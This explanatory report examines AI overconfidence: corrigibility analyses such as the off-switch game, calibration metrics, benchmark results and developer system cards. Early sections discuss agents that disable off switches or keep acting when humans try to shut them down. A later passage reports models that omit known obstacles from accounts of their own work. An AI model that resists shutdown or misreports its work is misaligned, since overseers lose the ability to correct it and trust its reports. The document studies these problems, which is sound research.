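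A robot can be right to overrule a human. "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot made as uncertain as possible would defer so much that it would be of little use. In the paper's calculations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. The paper concludes that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

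The game covers a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, gather the information itself and then decide. Uncertainty remains central in later work. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

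### Agents that are uncertain about the wrong things

Even an uncertain agent can be impossible to correct if its starting assumptions are wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with an agent that chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one. Depending on what the human wants, the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The agent doesn't know which, but it can learn from the human's instructions.

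In one machine out of ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the machine calculates +54 where the true value is −50. It therefore calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both better than 1. It takes that action whatever the human says, and continues when the human tries to shut it down. It is still unsure what the human wants and can learn more, but nothing it learns would change its choice. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which is enough to make the machine harmful on average, whatever instructions the human gives.

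Carey worked with an error in the calculation of value, but says that a mistaken prior (the probabilities that an agent starts with) would produce the same problem with trivial changes. The off-switch example gives a milder version. Suppose a robot is 99% confident that its actions are good when only 60% of them are, and knows that its reviewer blocks 5% of good ones. It estimates an average value of 9.7 for acting without review and 9.4 for deferring to the reviewer, so it acts, believing that this protects the human from the reviewer's mistakes. The true averages are −2 for acting and 5.7 for deferring.

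The earlier proofs don't cover these machines because they assume that the agent's initial beliefs are correct. The same assumption underlies a disagreement about whether a robot that ignores a fallible human is working properly. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate in which one side considers this behavior a feature and Carey considers it a bug. Ignoring the human is correct for the car with the toddler but not for the machine with the reversed sign, and neither machine's own calculations can show which case applies to it.

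Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that the rest of the system has no incentive to disable, rather than leaving shutdown to the agent's judgment. He shows that programming the machine to obey a shutdown order makes it useful again, but only if it cannot avoid the situation in which the order can reach it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising a single reward cannot meet all five standard requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class. To keep the decision separate from the agent's ordinary goal, it proposes safety rewards that take priority over the task.

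### Whether language models resemble these agents

The robot in the off-switch game has a definite probability for each outcome, a numerical goal and a choice between acting and waiting. Whether a language model has any of these is disputed. If Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that models have no beliefs and never choose whether to answer, then a model that refuses a correction cannot be weighing its own judgment against the user's. It might be continuing the conversation the way arguments in its training text tend to continue.

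The SimpleQA results in Nature partly support comparing the models to agents, since all four abstained more when the penalties for errors were higher. An ideal agent with accurate probabilities would never expect to score below zero, because it could always abstain, but an agent with inflated probabilities would behave much as these models did. The models are therefore better compared to Carey's faulty machines than to the ideal robot. However, they only had to decide whether to answer a question, and no reviewer tried to overrule them.

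The game also differs from the bridge exchange in that the robot is unsure what the human wants, while the model is wrong about a date. The reasoning still applies if the user has information that the model lacks, but a model that overrates its knowledge of dates doesn't necessarily overrate its knowledge of what people want.

If models behaved like these agents, they would defend an answer more often when they were more confident of it and when the challenger was less reliable. Bing's dispute over the year fits this prediction poorly. Bing gave up the correct date as soon as the user objected, then defended the wrong one against the same user for the rest of the published conversation.

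## How stated confidence is scored against accuracy

To find out whether confident models are harder to correct, researchers first need to measure a model's confidence and how far it exceeds the model's accuracy. They choose questions with known answers, collect the model's answers along with some signal of confidence, mark each answer right or wrong, and compare the confidence with the marks. A mistake at any step can make a model look more or less overconfident than it is.

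### Choosing the questions

Most tests use trivia, exam questions or mathematics problems because they have checkable answers. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark, but a model guessing at random among four options will be right 25% of the time. Open questions, such as what year a bridge opened, are harder to guess correctly but also harder to mark.

The answer key may be wrong. Suppose a model answers every question correctly with 99% confidence, but the key has the wrong answer to 5 questions in 100. The model scores 95% and looks overconfident by 4 percentage points, although it was slightly underconfident. If a model is very accurate, a large share of its confident "errors" may be errors in the key, so evaluators should check these by hand. They should also check a random sample of the answers marked correct, because a model that has learned the same mistake as the key gets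 credit for it.

Leaked questions are harder to detect. Benchmarks circulate online, so a model may have seen a question and its answer in training. It will then probably answer correctly and confidently, but on unfamiliar questions its accuracy may fall while its confidence stays high. Evaluators can avoid this by writing new questions, but the facts must predate the end of the model's training data. Otherwise the test measures how the model handles facts it could not have learned.

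### Eliciting confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number, which works with any chatbot, but models use few of the available numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. When the scale ran from 60 to 100 instead, the replies still clustered near the top, so a stated 95% may partly reflect a tendency to give high numbers.

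To test what affects stated confidence, Kim and Kang gave small open models an answer and asked only for the probability that it was right. On average, the models gave correct answers 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong ones. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the form used in the answer key raised confidence by 0.114, so wording seems to have mattered more than correctness.

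Token probabilities don't cluster at round numbers as stated confidence does, but the evaluator needs access to them. An answer usually has several tokens, and multiplying their probabilities would penalise long answers, so Kim and Kang used the geometric mean. The result depends heavily on the preceding text. When they compared a right answer with a wrong one, the token probability was higher for the right answer 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the prompt that had produced the answers. Stated confidence was higher for the right answer 70% of the time, so the choice of prompt determined which signal looked better.

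Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without written reasoning first. In the smaller of two versions, an answer with a higher token probability was more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but less likely to be right when reasoning was on. An evaluator who checked this relationship in one mode and relied on it in the other would trust the wrong answers.

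Evaluators can also gauge a model's confidence by how often it repeats an answer when asked again. For open-ended questions, a common refinement called semantic entropy groups replies that mean the same thing and measures how widely the replies spread across the groups. It is zero if all the replies fall into one group.

Agreement measures how consistent a model is, and a model can be consistently wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that a model repeated in all of 15 further samples. On these, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers no better than chance, and sometimes worse. Poor performance was to be expected, because the errors had been selected for their consistency. More worryingly, such errors did not become rarer in larger models, although other errors did. But a second model consistently made the same error on only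 9.6% of the questions that one model consistently got wrong, so comparing answers across models may catch mistakes that resampling one model misses.

Reasoning may make the problem worse. Althoubi drew eight answers per question and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question were identical. This chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller version of Qwen3 on a set of 500 mathematics problems, it was 51% with reasoning on and 38% with it off. The comparisons cover only two sizes of one model, but each uses the same parameters in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the result.

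*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that ten-sample consistency separates right from wrong answers nearly perfectly, but it measures consistency by counting how many of the ten samples the answer key marked as correct. A user without the key could count only how many samples agreed with each other, which is a much weaker signal.

Evaluators can also infer confidence from hedging words such as "probably" or "I think". This suits long replies, where a number for every claim would be awkward, but the words have no fixed values. If raters take "I believe" to mean anything from 50% to 90%, an evaluator who counts it as 70% affects the score of every claim that uses the phrase.

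*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and reports that prompt wording has large effects and that no method is always best. A claim that a model is overconfident should therefore include the method and the prompt.

### Grading the answers

The way open answers are marked affects how overconfident a model appears. If the key says "1932", a program that accepts only an exact match will reject "It opened in March 1932". When Kim and Kang switched from a rule that accepted such sentences to exact matching, measured accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points on average. The models' stated confidence had not changed, so their measured overconfidence rose by the same amount.

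Grading errors affect some models more than others. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) compared an automatic grader with 1,200 human judgments. The grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's, mainly because some models put the answer inside a longer sentence. In earlier versions of the paper, Cacioli had reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. After Cacioli corrected the grading, this pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other, and the model that had ranked first for informative confidence fell to third of four.

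Many evaluators now use a language model as the grader because it handles varied wording better. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes earlier work in which model judges without a reference answer agreed with human experts mainly on questions the judges could have answered themselves. Such a judge is least reliable on hard questions, where overconfidence matters most. Giving the judge the correct answer should help, but people should still check a sample of the marks for each model separately.

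### Scoring calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 80 answers with 95% confidence, of which 60 are right, and 20 answers with 60% confidence, of which 10 are right. Its accuracy is 70% and its mean confidence is 88%, so it is overconfident by 18 percentage points.

A reliability diagram shows at which confidence levels a model is overconfident. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin as a point, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Here both points lie below the diagonal, one at 95% confidence and 75% accuracy and the other at 60% confidence and 50% accuracy.

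Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

The sum runs over the bins, n is the number of answers in a bin, and N is the total number of answers. In the example, ECE is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18. It equals the overall gap only because the model is overconfident in both bins. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so an underconfident model could also score 0.18.

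The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c in an answer and the outcome z, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c − z)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A right answer at 95% confidence adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the total, while a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The example's total is 60 × 0.0025 + 20 × 0.9025 + 10 × 0.16 + 10 × 0.36 = 23.4, which divided by 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.234. A model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right, so exaggerating its confidence makes that score worse.

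A second model with the same accuracy assigns 70% confidence to every answer. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, both better than the first model's. But only the first model's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check, because the answers it assigns 95% confidence are right more often than those it assigns 60%.

Splitting the Brier score into three parts explains the result. The first part is miscalibration, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.034 for the first model and 0 for the second. The second part measures how well confidence separates stronger from weaker answers, and it is subtracted from the score. It is 0.010 for the first model and 0 for the second. The third part is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.21 for both. The first model therefore scores 0.034 − 0.010 + 0.21 = 0.234, which is worse than the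 second model's 0.21 because its overconfidence adds more to the score than its ability to separate answers subtracts.

### Scoring discrimination

AUROC measures only the separation, by comparing pairs of right and wrong answers and counting ties as half:

AUROC = Pr(right answer higher) + ½ × Pr(tie)

Pairing each of the first model's 70 right answers with each of its 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 60 × 10 = 600 of them, and the two tie in 60 × 20 + 10 × 10 = 1,300. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (600 + 650)/2,100, or about 0.60. The model that always gives 70% confidence ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as chance.

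AUROC uses only the order of the confidence values, so it cannot detect overconfidence. An evaluator therefore needs at least one measure of calibration and one of discrimination.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve" and comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain how to apply it to self-knowledge. The researcher picks a threshold for high confidence and calculates two rates. The hit rate is the share of right answers given with high confidence, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for wrong answers. With the threshold at 95%, the example has a hit rate of 60/70, or 86%, and a false-alarm rate of 20/30, or 67%. Plotting the two rates for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC.

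Fleming and Lau warn that AUROC also depends on how well someone does the task. A person guessing at random on a two-choice task can't know which answers are right, since the right ones are flukes. To allow for this, psychologists compare two quantities. The first, d′, measures performance on the task itself. If the task is to say whether a sentence is missing a "the", then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

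The hit rate is how often the model answers "missing" when a word is missing, and the false-alarm rate is how often it does so when nothing is missing. The function z converts a proportion into a distance on the bell curve, so rates of 84% and 16% give a d′ of about 2. The second quantity, meta-d′, is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, their ratio is 0.7, so 30% of the evidence available for the answers was lost when rating confidence.

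In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) ran this missing-word task and two other two-choice tasks on three models. AUROC largely followed task performance, with a correlation of 0.9. In one comparison across models and tasks, AUROC was higher for one model and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was higher for the other. Differences in AUROC between an easy task and a hard one may therefore be a poor measure of self-knowledge.

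The correction works only for two-choice tasks. An open question such as "When did the bridge open?" has no second option to confuse with the first. Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* argues that researchers who apply the formula to open questions calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, so the ratio stays near 1 however the model behaves. This also casts doubt on Dai and Wang's finding that a scale from 0 to 20 works better than one from 0 to 100, because they used meta-d′ on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions.

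Cacioli instead calculates how much a model's stated confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right, as a share of the total uncertainty. For the 100 answers above, the share is about 4%, so knowing whether the stated confidence was 95% or 60% helps very little in predicting whether an answer is right.

### Scores that count abstention

A model's stated confidence is useful mainly if somebody acts on it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does. Kalai and colleagues propose letting the model abstain and deducting more for a wrong answer than for an abstention, which is one way to score how the model acts on its confidence.

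If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 2 and abstaining scores 0, answering is worthwhile above 67% confidence. Suppose two models each face 100 questions. The first is 95% confident in 80 of its answers, of which 60 are correct, and below 67% on the rest. It gives only those 80 answers and scores 60 − 2 × 20 = 20. The second model is 70% confident in every answer and is right 70 times, so it answers everything and scores 70 − 2 × 30 = 10. If a wrong answer loses 9 points instead, the threshold rises to 90%. The first model still gives its 80 answers and scores 60 − 9 × 20 = −120, while the second abstains throughout and scores 0.

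The table adds a third model, which gives the same answers as the first but with a stated confidence of 75% instead of 95%, and 50% instead of 60%.

| | 95% or 60% | Always 70% | 75% or 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.234 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Points if an error loses 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
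| Points if an error loses 9 | −120 | 0 | 0 |

The first model's overconfidence does no harm when errors have minor consequences, because 95% and 75% are both above the threshold, but it does serious harm when the consequences are severe. A developer can turn the first model into the third by relabelling its confidence, but must first measure its accuracy at each confidence level. The new labels may be inaccurate for other kinds of question.

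Good discrimination also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Althoubi tried using confidence to weight the votes when a model answers a question several times. In 280 combinations of method, model and question set, no weighting reliably beat a plain majority vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the majority vote 98.5% of the time, so the confidence signals rarely changed the result, even though some of them discriminated well.

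### Whether hedging matches uncertainty

An evaluator can convert a model's hedging words into numbers and score them against accuracy, like any other stated confidence. The evaluator can also compare those numbers with another signal from the same model to see whether its wording reflects its own uncertainty. For example, if raters take "I believe" to mean 70% confidence and the model gives the same answer in 95 of 100 samples, its wording understates its consistency by 25 percentage points. The evaluator averages such gaps over many answers to get a score.

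*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, makes the second comparison with a rank correlation between the confidence that models express and their internal probabilities. A rank correlation measures only whether the two signals put the translations in the same order. Like AUROC, it could be perfect even if every statement of confidence were far too strong.

A model's stated confidence can match its consistency across samples without matching its accuracy. If a model gives the same wrong date in every sample and calls it "definitely" right, its wording matches its consistency but will still mislead a reader.

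### What bins and averages hide

ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. Suppose half the answers in a bin have 81% confidence and 95% accuracy, and the other half have 89% confidence and 75% accuracy. The bin averages 85% on both measures, so it adds nothing to ECE, although each half is off by 14 percentage points. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes the risk that opposite errors cancel out.

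Narrower bins reduce the cancelling but contain fewer answers, so chance has more influence. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers at 70% confidence will get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time, and ECE counts any other result as error. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that binned ECE therefore comes out above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. Models also tend to state a few round numbers, which leaves most bins sparse or empty.

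One remedy is to use the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, as *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) does. But the number of bins doesn't always matter much. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tried between 5 and 25 bins and found each time that two models were worse calibrated in other languages than in English.

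Question difficulty has a larger effect on comparisons. If two models always state 95% confidence, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their expected calibration errors (ECE) are 0.05 and 0.35. The difference comes entirely from accuracy, and giving one model easier questions would have the same effect. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found that in real comparisons larger gaps in accuracy also went with larger gaps in ECE.

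Yang and colleagues propose comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, or reweighting one model's answers to match the other's accuracy. These corrections often reversed which model looked better calibrated, but they also change what the score measures. A model that always says 90% and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet reweighting its answers to match another model's 60% accuracy would give it a calibration error of 0.30. The corrected scores are useful for showing how confident each model is when right and when wrong, but a user deciding whether to believe a stated 90% needs the original score.

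Differences in difficulty between subjects can also inflate AUROC. On a test that mixes simple arithmetic with obscure birthdays, a model could score well by stating 95% confidence for every sum and 60% for every birthday, even though those numbers don't distinguish its correct birthdays from its wrong ones. Reporting AUROC separately for each subject would expose this.

### Testing a claim never to err

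Measuring calibration takes many answers, but one verified error is enough to disprove a model's claim that it never makes mistakes. The model in the bridge exchange produced such a claim about matters of record, and its answer of 1930 was a mistake of that kind. The error has to be verified because the answer key may be wrong. If 1% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that makes no errors will appear to make about ten in 1,000 questions.

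A long run of right answers can't prove the claim, but it does limit how often the model errs. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the reasoning behind the 3% limit for 100 reruns of an incident. After 1,000 right answers and no wrong ones, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. (The 95% describes the reliability of the method, not the model's own confidence.) To support a stated confidence of 99.99%, which allows one error in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 right answers and no wrong ones.

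The bound holds only for the kind of question tested, and only if the evaluator draws the questions independently and at random. Asking 1,000 times what year the bridge opened tests one fact, and asking 1,000 leaked questions mostly tests memory.

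## What question tests show about released models

Early tests suggested that large language models' confidence in their answers matched their accuracy fairly well. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the token probability of each letter. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right about as often as its probabilities implied, and calibration improved with size. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

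For open-ended questions, Kadavath and colleagues had a model propose an answer, then asked it whether the answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "True". This probability also helped predict whether the answer was correct, especially when the model first saw several of its other attempts at the question.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training. On part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, its expected calibration error (the average gap between probability and accuracy) rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. Kadavath and colleagues had seen similar miscalibration in a model trained on human ratings, and could largely correct it by rescaling the probabilities.

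Both experiments used token probabilities. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong and colleagues (2023) instead asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. Most replies fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and were well above the models' accuracy. GPT-4 did better than weaker models but still poorly. Cacioli cites another 2023 experiment, by Tian and colleagues, on models trained on human ratings. The models' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, but it was still too high when the prompt simply asked for a number.

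The confidence signals and the questions both changed between the 2022 and 2023 tests, so the results don't show a steady decline from good calibration to bad. After post-training, GPT-4's token probabilities were off by about seven points on exam questions, a small error compared with those found in later tests of stated confidence.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

By the mid-2020s, leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, and its exam questions had become too easy to tell them apart. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors gave this as their reason for building Humanity's Last Exam, which they describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 experts wrote its questions, in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest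 need a short answer that a program can check. For each question, the model gives an answer and its confidence from 0% to 100%.

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* reports that leading models "systematically exhibit uncalibrated overconfidence" on these questions. The first results were extreme. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, answered about 3% correctly and had a calibration error of roughly 90 percentage points. On the exam's leaderboard in 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 25% and a calibration error of 50 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 22% and 72 points. (The exam squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight than ordinary expected calibration error does.)

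Part of the improvement since GPT-4o comes from higher accuracy, which shrinks an overconfident model's calibration error even if its stated confidence never changes. But accuracy can't explain the difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were less than four points apart in accuracy and 22 apart in calibration error. GPT-5 must have stated lower confidence on at least some of the questions it got wrong.

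The way the organisers chose the questions also inflates these errors. They tried each candidate question on the leading models of the time and rejected it if the models could answer it. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 1,000 ordinary exam questions and gets 900 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but an examiner who keeps only the 100 it got wrong will find 90% confidence and no correct answers. Humanity's Last Exam therefore doesn't show how far to trust a model that states 90% confidence on an ordinary question. It is better suited to the narrower question of whether a model states low confidence when it can't answer. The bias should be weaker for later models, which weren't used to select the questions, though it won't vanish if they make the same mistakes as earlier ones.

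### Tests that let a model decline

A model can also show doubt by not answering. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions built at OpenAI, o4-mini guessed and GPT-5-mini often abstained. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, also reports tests in which models stated their confidence. Every model tested overstated its confidence, but GPT-4o was better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview better than o1-mini. The larger models were also more accurate, so this comparison has the same problem as the one above.

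Some of SimpleQA's answers were wrong and some of its questions near-duplicates, so Haas and colleagues (2025) at Google cut it to 1,000 checked questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score at publication, 55.6. The score, called F1, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right:

F1 = 2C/(N + A)

Here C is the number of correct answers, N the number of questions and A the number of attempts. An extra guess raises the score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so a model with an F1 of 70% gains from any guess that is more than 35% likely to be right. This is a weaker incentive to guess than plain accuracy provides, but a model can still score well while making many confident errors.

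AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis published in November 2025, is stricter. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer deducts one, and an abstention leaves the score unchanged. The result is then scaled to run from −100 to 100. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the original paper, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. A model with a negative score gave more wrong answers than right ones, although it was free to abstain.

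Gemini 3 Pro took the lead later that month with a score of 13. It answered about 53% of the questions correctly, far more than any earlier model. But on the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining 88% of the time, about the same rate as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

With its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, that 88% fell to about 50% in February 2026, while accuracy changed little and the score rose to about 30. As with GPT-5 on SimpleQA, abstaining at random would have lowered the score, so the newer model must have mainly withheld answers that would have been wrong. This is the clearest evidence in these tests that a developer can improve how a model handles questions it can't answer separately from improving its knowledge, and that greater knowledge alone doesn't bring this improvement.

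Another advantage of these results is that Artificial Analysis doesn't make the models it tests. But the results, like the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, don't account for hedged answers.

### How people compare

Overconfidence is common in people too, so overconfidence in a model is weak evidence that it judges itself worse than a person would. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave the same tasks to people and to versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The tasks were to predict American football results and Oscar winners, identify Pictionary drawings, and answer questions about trivia and life at a university. Overall, the models' confidence matched their accuracy about as well as the people's did, sometimes slightly better. Both groups tended to be overconfident.

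Cash and colleagues asked people and models to estimate their scores before and after a task. People who had done worse than they expected usually lowered their estimate afterwards, but the models often did not. In the Pictionary task, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 drawings. It identified fewer than one on average, then estimated that it had identified about 14.

A person struggling with a drawing notices the struggle and can use it to judge their score without being told the answers. Gemini seems to have lacked this cue or not used it. The comparison covers chatbots from 2023 and 2024, and Gemini's drawing result was its worst, so it would be rash to apply the number to current models. The experiment is more useful for showing that a model can match people on one measure of self-assessment and do far worse on another.

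### Confidence that hardly varies

Stated confidence can also fail by being nearly the same for every answer. Cacioli summarises an earlier study that applied methods from signal detection theory to seven frontier models. The study rated each model's stated confidence as valid, indeterminate or invalid, and all seven were rated invalid.

Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small model that Cacioli tested in more detail, shows the problem most clearly. Cacioli prompted it to give an answer followed by its confidence as a percentage. On 1,000 trivia questions, the model was right 57% of the time but gave near-maximum confidence to 98% of its answers. Its AUROC was 0.55 on these questions, barely better than chance, and 0.54 on 498 exam questions from MMLU. A measure of how widely the model's token probabilities were spread at the start of the answer did better, with an AUROC of 0.70 on the same trivia questions.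 The token probabilities therefore contained information about the model's errors that the stated percentages left out.

If a model like this became accurate enough to justify its near-maximum confidence, its calibration error would fall to almost zero, but its confidence still wouldn't help a user find the remaining errors. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge in a very accurate model.

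Cacioli concludes from the wider research programme that the quality of a model's confidence signal does not simply follow its accuracy or size. This conclusion deserves some caution, because a correction to the grading had already weakened an earlier claim by Cacioli about the same relationship. The wording of the prompt, which simply asked for a percentage, may also explain part of the failure. Stated confidence did better in Kim and Kang's experiment, which used a different prompt and other small models.

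Stronger models get better calibration scores mostly because they are right more often. Some, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, also decline to answer more of the questions they would have got wrong, but its predecessor led on knowledge without this improvement.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers release a system card, a report on testing and safety, with most major models. These cards cover newer models than most academic papers do, but the developer chooses the questions, grades the replies and decides which figures to publish.

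Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that hallucination and sycophancy are "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the more detailed card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic separates factual hallucinations from input hallucinations, which are errors about the material a model was given. It also tests whether the model resists false premises, as in the question "Which minister opened the Sydney Harbour Bridge in 1930?" The bridge opened in 1932, so a good reply corrects the date instead of supplying a name. Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. Anthropic defines calibration to include not guessing when confidence is low, so its tests cover how a model acts on its doubt as well as how it expresses it.

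Anthropic's card for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". The card describes a trial in which teams of experts used the model on two difficult technical problems, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. Most participants, 13 of 16 on the first problem and 14 of 16 on the second, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But the model overestimated the novelty of ideas that were only small variations on existing work, and it cited papers with only shallow relevance. Anthropic adds that earlier models had the same weakness.

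"Calibrated" has a looser meaning here than in the question tests, because nobody compared stated percentages with a count of right and wrong answers, and experts can disagree about what is new. Still, the finding is close to what a researcher would want to know, since a scientist asking for ideas has no answer key. It also shows that a model can be very useful to experts while misjudging the value of its output. The evaluation organisation METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, but the findings Mowshowitz quotes are about how much research work the model can do, so they neither confirm nor contradict the finding about novelty.

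OpenAI's latest results show that factual reliability can get worse between versions of the same product. On 29 October 2026 the company updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its replies shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the updated model made more factual errors in OpenAI's own tests than the 7 October version on all six measures, though fewer than August's GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI gives the error rates only in a chart.

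OpenAI did publish figures for HealthBench, its set of health questions. The average reply became about 12% shorter, and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 after an adjustment for length. On the harder questions it fell from 27.2 to 22.8. Shorter replies have room for fewer claims, so they might be expected to contain fewer errors per reply. If OpenAI counted errors per claim instead, the update may have removed more correct claims than wrong ones. Either way, the update made the model less flattering but not more accurate, so a user who took the plainer tone as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

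Measured error rates also depend on which conversations are tested. OpenAI's card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026, version of 7 October) has one section on hallucinations and another on cases flagged by users. Flagged cases can show whether a known problem has gone away, but their error rate would probably exaggerate the rate in ordinary use, because users flag replies that seem wrong.

*Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest*, on the Polish site GeekWeek, reports a large reduction in hallucinations for the more capable GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released to paying ChatGPT users in November. But Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, the related models for businesses and developers, were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. A developer could therefore report, in the same month, that its models had improved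 on factual questions and become less candid about their own work.

All these results come from the developers, and no outside group has repeated the tests. The admissions of weakness are probably more reliable than the claims of improvement, since a company has little reason to invent a fault in a product it is about to sell. But a factual error rate measures overconfidence only if the test also records how sure the model sounded.

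### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A model that never makes mistakes would answer easy questions correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind published in November 2026, comes close to checking this. It tests 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

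The questions form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran each model repeatedly and calculated two scores. The first measures what the model is capable of, giving credit if it can succeed within four attempts. The second measures what a user can rely on, requiring the model to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related questions.

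| | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Single answers correct | 96% to 98% |
| Families solved within four attempts | 100% |
| Families solved consistently | 80.5% to 92.4% |

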